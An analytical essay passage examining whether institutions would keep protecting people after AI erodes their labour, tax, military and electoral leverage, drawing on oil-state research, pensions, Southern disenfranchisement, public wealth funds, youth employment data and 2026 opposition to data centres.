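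Historical cases can only partly test the second step. Kulveit and colleagues write that our institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because we have never seen institutions without it. For the same reason, nobody has observed what happens when that dependence ends. Handloom weavers lost their leverage while most other people kept theirs. Mill children had no leverage, but gained protection through adults who had some. If nearly everyone were in the weavers' position, far fewer adults would have the leverage to protect others.

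### Strikes and taxes

Some kinds of leverage would take far more capable AI to weaken than others. To weaken a strike, AI has to replace only the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage simply because employers will have an alternative to their workers. In the wage formula, that alternative raises what a firm can earn without them. It doesn't have to be as good as the workers. If software can answer two-thirds of a call centre's questions, the owner can probably hold out longer in a strike than the staff can.

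Manual workers may keep their leverage for longer than office workers, because software alone cannot rewire a building or mend a burst water main. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect capable robots to arrive later than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Some people could even gain leverage for a time. If AI does nine tasks in ten and a person must still do the tenth, that person can stop the other nine by refusing to work, much as a few car workers in the 1930s could stop an assembly line.

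Kulveit and colleagues include a simulation, inspired by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. While people are scarce, cheaper machines make the work that only people can do more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, so many people compete for them that wages fall. Drago and Laine point to another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which automation spreads quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Workers in general would lose their bargaining power for good only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

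Drago and Laine imagine a system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. If firms could buy such a system, they would have no reason to pay a person more than $10,000 for the same work, and few people in a rich country could live on that. Unlike wages, the price of AI has no minimum set by what people need to eat.

For governments to stop depending on their citizens for money, AI would have to earn a large part of the national income, and governments would have to be able to tax those earnings. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living on AI profits has less need to make its people productive or to listen to them, and they compare it to a rentier state, which lives mainly on oil or similar income. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022 company taxes provided 11.5 percent of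 government revenue in the average rich country, while Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent.

If people live on state payments, the sales tax they pay only returns the government's own money, so it would not make the government depend on them again. But a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend heavily on them, so some of the leverage that taxpayers lost would pass to the companies' owners.

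### Soldiers, revolt and votes

A government that recruits its soldiers and police from the population cannot treat people too badly, because the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individuals may refuse an order to shoot. To remove this check completely, AI would have to control machines that can patrol, fight and make arrests, and somebody or something would have to maintain those machines. A ruler would not need to remove the check completely if a few thousand well-paid people could direct a very large automated force.

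Drago and Laine cite a historical precedent from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and power concentrated in their hands. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more widely. Automated weapons could undo that change if governments alone can get them. Drago and Laine think cheap drones could make armed uprisings hopeless, but rebels might also arm themselves with cheap weapons, as ordinary men did with iron.

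Stopping a revolt before it starts requires much less of AI than replacing workers does. Kulveit and colleagues think governments could use AI to predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on anyone. The AI would only have to pick out the organisers from phone records, payments and camera footage. In *The Next Great Transformation*, published in The Ideas Letter, Jeremy Shapiro, research director at the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that China had more than 200 million surveillance cameras by 2021. In the Xinjiang region, the authorities combine footage with data from smartphones and financial transactions so that police can step in before anyone has acted. The farm labourers who signed their letters "Captain Swing" relied on anonymity. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites give way only in the rare moments when people can act together, and good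 surveillance could make those moments rarer.

But a government that watches people with cameras still needs police to arrest them, and human police may refuse to round up their own neighbours. The order in which AI replaces workers could therefore matter a great deal. If it replaces office workers long before police, a government would face millions of aggrieved people while still relying on their relatives in the police to control them.

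People can vote without having a job, so automation does not take the vote away directly. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which elections could continue but matter less. In the first, politicians rely on AI to suggest laws, write them and explain existing ones, until neither they nor the voters fully understand what the government is doing. This requires politicians who trust AI, and AI that is good at legal work, some of which it already does. In the second, rulers cut back people's rights because doing so has become less risky. Rulers who ignored voters used to risk strikes, lost revenue and mutiny. If AI removed those risks, only law, habit and the rulers' own beliefs would protect the vote.

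### When everyone depends on the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits of AI and sharing them out would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Suppose people earn 60 and pay 20 of it in tax, and these taxes fund most of the government's spending. The government would be in serious trouble if people stopped working or paying. Now suppose AI does all the work, people earn nothing, and the government taxes AI companies and pays people 80. People have twice as much to spend as before, but they depend on the government for all of it, and the government would lose no revenue if they stopped cooperating.

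The payments might still continue for generations, but people would have only political means of keeping them, and the government would have less reason to respond to political pressure. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with culture. People might ask the state to restrict AI systems that manipulate them, but a state that decides what AI may tell people gains power over how people judge the state.

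Shareholders in AI companies would have property rights that benefit claimants lack, but they would depend on courts and police to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people could become too weak to defend their property. They also cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong position at the start. This example is weak because, by Halperin's account, landed families still dominated British cabinets more than a century after the first factories. But those families had a great deal of control over Parliament as well as their land, and someone with a few shares in an AI company would have no such control.

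### Who would hold power instead

Garfinkel (2021) made an earlier, narrower version of the argument in *Is democracy a fad?*, about the future of democracy over the coming centuries. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so he thought its recent success gave little reason to expect it to last.

He then used Acemoglu and Robinson's work to explain why it might not. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because a car factory is harder to divide than an estate and because factory owners gained from educated workers. They also had more to fear from refusing people the vote, since city crowds and mass armies were dangerous. Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, while a large population living on welfare would have good reason to vote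 for redistribution.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that rulers would no longer need people. In Garfinkel's version, rulers would also have a stronger motive to stop people from voting. He expects redistribution to do less economic damage once income no longer depends on anyone's effort. A democracy could then share out the gains more easily, but the rich would therefore have more to lose by letting democracy survive.

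Drago and Laine base their version on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse governments and poorer people than more diverse economies. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, and that AGI would remove the first reason and weaken the second. They also describe how AI might replace people inside a large firm, a process they call pyramid replacement. The firm first stops hiring junior staff because AI can do their work, then replaces existing staff from the bottom upwards. Eventually the board may decide that it doesn't need a chief executive either, though Drago and Laine admit that this last stage is speculative.

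Garfinkel, like Drago and Laine, mostly imagines a human elite in control, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think elites could lose power too, as owners and ministers hand over to AI decisions that have become too fast and complicated for them to follow.

Drago and Laine are more hopeful about remedies. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, and to put it in the hands of as many people as possible. But they argue that competition forces firms to adopt whatever works best for the price, and a firm that can save money by replacing its staff will buy AI that does so if anyone sells it. Their plan could work only if AI that helps workers were more profitable or governments restricted AI that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because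 each limit that costs money gives companies and countries a reason to get around it.

Writers also disagree about how likely any of this is. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine say the outcome they describe will happen if nobody acts. Garfinkel thinks democracy will probably decline, but warns that theories about why it spread are very hard to confirm.

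### Expecting a backlash

Polanyi would have expected people to resist long before they lost all their influence. In The Ideas Letter, Shapiro applies Polanyi's theory to AI and thinks a backlash is nearly certain but could be progressive or authoritarian. He thinks countries that fail to protect their people will become unstable and lose out to foreign rivals. If so, even a ruler who cares only about power should want to cushion the shock. Shapiro's example is China, which he believes has held back driverless taxis partly because millions of people drive for a living. Meanwhile, it has sped up automation in factories and elder care, where workers are becoming scarce.

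This is a serious alternative to the idea that rulers protect only the people whose work they need. Chinese taxi drivers cannot vote their government out, and machines could do much of their work, yet on Shapiro's account the government protects them because it fears disorder. If so, their protection depends on a threat that surveillance and automated policing would weaken. Shapiro is also too confident about the past. He writes that economic orders without social protection do not survive for very long, but British rule in India outlasted repeated famines.

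He concedes much of the argument himself. If output comes from data and computing power instead of human effort, he writes, "labor-centered embedding tools lose traction". A union can bargain only over wages that employers pay, and social insurance funded by workers and employers, as the early German and British schemes mostly were, shrinks along with the payroll.

Shapiro would therefore protect incomes instead of jobs, with guaranteed minimum incomes, taxes on excess profits and public funds that invest in AI. He also wants governments to support work in care and education, because cash alone would not replace the standing people get from a job. But these measures would make people more dependent on the state, and Shapiro doubts that governments can tax AI companies effectively while competing to attract them.

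### Young workers in 2026

So far AI has not made workers in general unnecessary. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that AI could affect.

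Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left 19 percent fewer young people in exposed jobs than if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them or cut their pay. It appears mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

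Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample, which has few very small firms, than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive credit is unlikely to explain it.

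Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. The economist David Deming, interviewed in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in recent graduates' unemployment.

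Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, as a new class of graduates entered the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of a link with remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment had also risen for three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

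These results conflict less than they seem. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the gap in the payroll study, but the household survey counts her as employed. AI could therefore be closing some careers to young people without raising their unemployment rate. The household survey is also too small to measure narrow groups precisely, so it could miss a modest effect.

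Evidence from other countries looks more like the payroll study's findings. The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found lower hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, the Bank of Korea found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of that fall in industries highly exposed to AI. Workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. South Korea's shrinking young population accounts for some of the fall but does not obviously explain why almost all of it happened in those industries. The investment bank Goldman Sachs found call-centre employment 39 percent below its earlier trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent in Germany,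 though it cautioned that AI might not be the only cause.

Pyramid replacement would begin in much the same way, with firms that stop hiring juniors but dismiss hardly anyone. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the later stages will follow, because remote work could have the same early effect and experienced workers have so far kept their jobs. But the pattern still matters for leverage. Under the wage formula, a cheaper substitute should push down pay, yet pay has held up, so people with jobs have less reason to strike. Most of the loss has fallen on people whom employers never hired, and they can't strike because they have no work to withhold.

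## Whether protection can outlast economic leverage

The weakest step in the argument about gradual disempowerment is the inference that institutions will stop protecting people once they no longer need them. Many people already live safely without anyone needing their work. Retired people, for example, have no work to withhold, yet rich countries spend more on old-age pensions than on any other cash benefit. But these people live in societies that still need most other people's work, so we have to ask in each case what protects them.

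### Governments that live on oil

Oil states come closest to a real test, since a government that sells oil needs few people to produce it and can tax the rest lightly. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored how democratic each one was from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion and each country's earlier score, he found that reliance on oil exports led to less democracy five years later. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of national output, would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many more people per dollar earned and brings governments less money directly, so we would expect this difference if rulers listen to people they need.

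Ross then tested possible reasons for this effect. Governments that relied more on ordinary personal and business taxes tended to become more democratic, and allowing for these taxes reduced the oil effect by 17 percent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though they did not have proportionally more soldiers, and allowing for military spending reduced the effect by 6 percent. The link between taxes and democracy matters most for AI, but it explains only a small part of what Ross found. It also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one.

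Countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. Ross reported in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this objection much further in 2011, following countries over time with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, they thought at most eight had suffered politically.

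Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, answered that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's political effects. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had counted oil states' moves toward democracy as evidence against a curse, although countries without oil had moved much further in the same years.

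The reply is convincing about the period since 1980. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also found a negative effect only after governments took control of the oil money. The timing matters for AI because it suggests that a valuable resource does little to free rulers from their people until they collect the income themselves.

If oil money makes rulers less responsive, losing it should make them more so. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found that 33 of 36 producers had become more democratic ten years after their output peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries. This is useful evidence because it compares the same countries before and after the peak, but it isn't conclusive,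 since war or bad management can both reduce oil production and weaken a dictator.

Latin America does not fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argued that oil money can pay for schools and pensions without heavy taxes on the rich, who then have less to fear from poor voters. Garfinkel expects automation to have the opposite effect, because the rich would have more to lose. Both could be right, depending on who owns the AI. If the state owned most of it, the profits might reassure the rich as oil money did in Dunning's account, but if the rich owned it, voters would want to tax those profits.

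Ross's scores measure whether people have a say in government, and people can lose that say and still be well looked after. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and employs most of those who have jobs. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population and do nearly all the work in private firms, but their right to stay usually depends on an employer. The country depends on their work, yet they have far less protection than citizens, whose work it could mostly do without. Protection there depends on citizenship, and the government decides who is a citizen. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, and over the following year the government took citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

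### Norway before and after oil

Norway had a working democracy long before it found oil. Nearly all men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913, while drillers found the first large oil field in 1969. By then the country had strong parties, courts and unions, and a civil service that was hard to bribe. In 1990 parliament created a fund to invest oil revenue. Since 2001 most parties have accepted a rule that governments should normally spend only the fund's expected return, which limits how much oil money they can use to win voters' support when in power.

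Ross found no visible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. According to his model, this is partly because all three were already rich. In a country of 20 million people, the model predicts that a new field earning $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

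Norway is weaker proof than many people think that good institutions can survive a large influx of unearned money, because the country never stopped needing its people's work. Fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its output in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait, and most government revenue still comes from taxes on work, consumption and ordinary business. A Norwegian government that ignored its people could still face a general strike. Norway shows that a democracy can add oil money to its other income without being corrupted by it, but nobody knows how the same institutions would have fared if oil had also replaced the country's workers.

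Venezuela had oil before it became a lasting democracy in 1958. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company stopped work to try to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Oil was the country's most important industry, but Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of the company's employees and got enough oil flowing again to stay in power. Over the next two decades, the government made itself harder and harder to vote out. Venezuela's democracy was forty years old when Chávez took office, so age alone did not protect it.

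### Pensioners and disabled people

British governments have treated people of eighty better than healthy jobseekers of thirty, even though the jobseekers are more useful to employers. Since 2011 they have raised the basic state pension almost every year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever was highest. From 2016 to 2020 they froze most benefits for people of working age, which lost value as prices rose. Ministers knew that pensioners are much more likely to vote than young people.

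Pensions also make their recipients better at defending them. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that Social Security, the American public pension, turned retired people into some of the country's most active citizens by giving them time, a secure income and a benefit to protect. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

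Votes can't be the whole explanation, though. In a 2004 study of 142 countries, the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found no clear difference in pension spending between democracies and otherwise similar dictatorships. Dictators may have their own reasons to pay pensions, such as keeping the loyalty of retired soldiers and officials. Pensioners also have working children, as they did in Britain in 1908, and a government that let old people starve would anger the workers it needed.

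Working people have a more selfish reason to support pensions, which is that they expect to grow old. Most public pensions pay today's pensioners from today's wages, so the average pension is roughly

t × w × n

where t is the contribution rate, w is the average wage and n is the number of workers for each pensioner. If workers earn 100 and contribute 20 percent, and there are three of them for each pensioner, the pension is 60. They pay because they hope the next generation will do the same for them. Disability insurance works in a similar way, since anyone can have an accident.

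This bargain would be hard to sustain if AI did most of the work. With one worker for every two pensioners, the same contributions would pay only 10. The government would have to tax the AI's owners instead, and rich owners don't expect to need a state pension when they grow old. Pensioners and disabled people are protected now because most taxpayers fear being in the same position one day. The people paying the taxes in an automated economy would not necessarily share that fear.

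Disabled people have also won protection by disruption, even though many of them could not strike. In April 1977 about 150 disabled people and their supporters occupied federal offices in San Francisco to demand that the government sign rules putting into effect a 1973 law against discrimination by organisations that received federal money. They stayed for nearly four weeks, while members of the Black Panther Party brought them food and a machinists' union helped some of them travel to Washington. The government signed the rules. Police could have carried the protesters out at any time, but officials did not want the country to see it. The protesters' leverage depended on a free press and on politicians who cared what voters thought.

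Nazi Germany had neither. From 1940 its doctors used gas chambers to murder about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes, choosing many of them because they could not work. Officials calculated how much food and money each death saved. Families began to protest, and in August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen preached in Münster against the killings. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could kill injured workers, wounded soldiers and eventually everyone in his congregation who lived to be old.

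Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision, because the programme had already reached its planned number of victims. Galen had appealed to his listeners' kinship, religious belief and expectation of growing old, and the regime needed their morale during the war. Even so, he and the families may have achieved no more than making the killers more secretive. Doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until 1945. This is the worst historical case of what can happen to people whom a state considers useless, and it happened in a country with the world's oldest system of social insurance.

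Moral belief probably secures some support for people who have no leverage, and foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much. People in poor countries cannot vote in rich ones, and few could threaten them. In 2024 rich countries gave about a third of one percent of their national income in aid, while they spent about 20 percent on social programmes at home. This comparison understates the effect of moral belief in one way, because people feel more responsible for their fellow citizens, and overstates it in another, because governments also use aid to buy influence. Still, it suggests that people without leverage would get some support from moral belief alone, but far less than citizens of rich countries are used to.

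Less might be enough if AI made a country very rich. In the earlier example, national output grew from 100 to 1,000, and households had spent 70 before the change. Giving them 70 again would cost 7 percent of the new output. That is about a third of the share that rich countries now spend on social programmes, but about twenty times the share they give in foreign aid. Whoever controlled the money could pay this without being selfless, but they would have to be much more generous than rich countries now are to strangers.

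### Losing the vote while still needed

Black citizens of the American South lost most of their political power while the region's landowners depended on their labour. Congress had given Black men the vote after the Civil War, while Union troops occupied the South. In 1876 about three-quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina. The troops then withdrew, and white Democrats used violence and fraud to take control of the state governments. Some Black candidates kept winning elections, and federal prosecutors still pursued people who interfered with voting. But Congress failed to pass a stronger law in 1890 and repealed the main enforcement laws in 1894.

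Southern states could now take the vote away by law. Eleven introduced restrictions such as poll taxes and literacy tests between 1870 and 1910. A poll tax was never more than two dollars, but a sharecropper seldom had cash, and some states also required him to pay for every earlier year he had missed. A literacy test might require him to read and write out a paragraph of the constitution to an official's satisfaction.

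Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, measured the effects of poll taxes and literacy tests by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. The counties had similar farms and labour markets, but their states adopted the laws at different times. Each poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10 to 23 percent, so a county with 20 teachers for 1,000 Black children would have been left with 15 to 18. White schools showed no significant change.

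Farmland rose in value by about 3.5 percent per acre, even though the Black population fell by about 4 percent and workers became scarcer. From this, Naidu estimated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their yearly income, while landowners gained 12 percent. Both estimates depend on an economic model and thin historical data, and he gives many caveats. The school result is more robust. It was very similar when he used every county instead of only those on borders, whereas the effect on land values shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

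Scholars have argued for decades about whether the laws or the earlier violence did more to end Black voting. The political scientist V. O. Key thought in 1949 that the laws mostly confirmed what had already happened. *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (2024) notes that the size of the laws' effect is not well known. Naidu's results are hard to reconcile with Key's view, because turnout and Black schooling fell after the laws passed. However, some of the lost voters were poor whites, so the fall in turnout does not measure Black voting alone.

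Landowners' need for labor set some limit on what they could do. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent, J. W. Joyner, warned against taking away what little schooling Black children had. "Their emigration in large numbers would result in a complication of the labor problem," he wrote. The economic historian Robert Margo found that Black families moved in search of better schools, and that this led districts to provide some education to people who could not vote. But this pressure works only if employers elsewhere want the people who leave. If AI made workers unnecessary everywhere, families could still threaten to leave, but no one would have an economic reason to keep them.

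Landowners' need for labour protected Black workers from complete neglect, but it also exposed them to coercion, because it gave landowners a reason to keep them poor and in place. Landowners backed laws that made it harder for workers to change employers, and some hired prisoners from the state.

This may be why things did not simply get worse when that need ended. Machines picked about 6 percent of American cotton in 1949 and about 96 percent twenty years later. During that change, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests across much of the South and sent in federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967. The economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in 2014 that state governments then sent more money to counties with larger Black populations. The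 economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argued that Southern congressmen had long weakened federal welfare programmes to keep farm workers dependent on landowners, and had less reason to do so once machines reduced the need for workers.

Votes can therefore protect people whose work is losing its value, and this is the best evidence against the claim that political rights only reflect economic need. But to win back their votes, Black Southerners had to boycott buses and shops, fill jails and gain the sympathy of Northern voters, including millions of Black people who had left the South. They also needed a federal government that was stronger than the states and willing to overrule them. Their rights had lapsed when that government lost interest in the 1890s. If a national government took away its own people's votes, no higher government could step in.

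### Owning shares instead of earning wages

If people lose their wages to machines, one obvious remedy is to give them a share of the machines. The stake would not have to be large. Suppose output is 1,000, the AI companies make profits of 500, and a public fund owns a fifth of the companies on everyone's behalf. If the companies paid out all their profits, households would receive 100, which is more than the 70 they used to spend in total.

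Shares can replace the income from work much more easily than the leverage it gives workers. A ward has to manage without the labour of a nurse who walks out, whereas a company's machines keep running when an unhappy shareholder sells to someone else. Shareholders can vote to change how a company behaves, but only if their shares carry enough votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls most of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. If an AI company were arranged in this way, a fifth of its shares might give the public a good income without any say in how the company is run.

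People can also sell their shares permanently, while nobody can legally sell a lifetime's labour in advance. In 1992 the Russian government gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold theirs for very little, or put them into funds that failed. Within a few years managers and a small number of investors controlled most of the valuable firms. A fund whose shares people cannot sell would avoid this problem, but they would then depend on whoever runs it.

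Alaska has had such a fund since 1976. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016, when oil prices had fallen and the budget was short, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, leaving each person with $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend competes for money with everything else in the budget. The dividend has survived since then because Alaskans vote, and candidates who want to cut it lose support.

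Property rights are only as secure as the power that enforces them. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the big oil companies refused to ship or sell the oil, and two years later the United States and Britain backed a coup that removed the prime minister. The companies kept their property rights in Iran for as long as they could punish a government that took them. In the 1970s they could no longer do this elsewhere, and they lost their property there even though they were among the richest companies in the world and had signed contracts. As Andersen and Ross describe, almost every oil exporter in the developing world took over foreign companies' property, and even governments that didn't could demand much better terms.

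Foreign companies had no votes in the countries that took their property, and few local people minded. If every citizen owned part of a national fund, a government that seized it would be taking property from its own voters. Broad ownership and democracy would therefore strengthen each other. If elections stopped mattering, the people's shares would be no better protected than the oil companies' contracts were. Citizens would then depend on rulers continuing to pay them out of habit, decency or fear. Most people also own very little of the AI industry now. They would need considerable political leverage to acquire a larger share, and the best time to use it would be while employers still needed them.

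### Whether people would resist in time

Many people would probably fight back before things got that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving this out. He says they treat technology as the actor and people as onlookers. They describe many ways in which one harm makes the next more likely, but hardly any in which a harm provokes people to stop it. He points out that periods of great technological change have repeatedly led to organised resistance, such as that of the Luddites and the Swing rioters.

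Jedlička expects the spread of AI to divide societies. People whose jobs and fortunes depended on it would defend it, and people who had lost work or independence would organise against it. Many of the losers would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers whom earlier machines displaced. He also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

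Jedlička's most original point is that people respond to what they believe is coming, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might force governments to restrict it long before it could, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it. He calls such a break a "social singularity", and thinks it could come before any technological one or prevent it altogether.

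This is a good criticism of any account in which people quietly accept their fate, but it is a weaker argument that they would win. The Luddites and the Swing rioters resisted, and the government hanged some of them. Jedlička accepts that an uprising might come only after a long period of gradual disempowerment, and that a failed one could strengthen the existing order for decades. Defenders of the gradual account can therefore argue that people would have to win while they still had leverage, which might be shrinking as their reasons to use it grew.

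A small formula can illustrate the problem. It is an illustration and not a finding, because nobody has measured any of this. Let d be the share of work that AI does. Suppose that people's anger grows in line with d, and that their power to disrupt the economy grows in line with 1 − d, the share of work that people still do. If pressure on governments depends on both, then

pressure = d(1 − d)

Pressure peaks at 0.25 when AI does half the work. It is 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, because people have plenty of power but little to be angry about. It is also 0.09 when AI does nine-tenths, because people are furious but can do very little.

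The formula leaves out votes, which people keep when they lose their jobs. If the vote adds a constant 0.5 to their power, pressure becomes d(1.5 − d).

| Share of work done by AI | Pressure without votes | Pressure with votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

When people can vote, pressure peaks later and hardly falls afterwards. Much therefore depends on whether voting remains effective once people have no work to withhold. American pensioners are a reason to think it could, but citizens in the South were disenfranchised, so this cannot be taken for granted.

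The time people have to act also depends on how fast automation spreads. Without votes, pressure stays above 0.16 while the share of work that AI does rises from 20 to 80 percent. That would take thirty years if the share grew by two percentage points a year, but only six if it grew by ten. The campaign for the ten-hour day took more than sixteen years, and during Engels' pause British workers waited even longer for wages to catch up with output. A movement that took as long as either would run out of time at the faster rate.

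Jedlička's point about expectations could make the calculation more favourable to people. If anger depends on how much work people expect AI to do, it can be high while AI still does very little. If AI did a tenth of the work but people expected it to do eight-tenths soon, pressure would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, nearly three times the peak in the simple version. For this to happen, people would have to believe a forecast that experts dispute and that many companies have an interest in playing down. They would also have to agree on what to demand. Foresight did not help the handloom weavers, who could see the power loom coming for years.

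## Pushback against AI and the levers it uses

In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of American voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Few of them had lost their jobs to AI by then. Froman (2026), in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, compares the mood to the reaction against globalisation, when people also feared for their jobs, thought that a few companies and investors were taking most of the gains, and felt that strangers far away were deciding how they would live.

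Jedlička hoped that people would resist AI while they still had leverage, and many have started to. Their most visible success has been in stopping the construction of data centers.

### Land and permits

AI runs on computers in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. To build one, a company needs land, permission from a local government and, usually, a connection to the power grid. Residents who worry about noise, water or their electricity bills can press officials to refuse permission.

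Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In all of 2025, opponents had blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (Wooldridge, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The research firm Relae, which counts only cancellations, found 16 in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five, according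 to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

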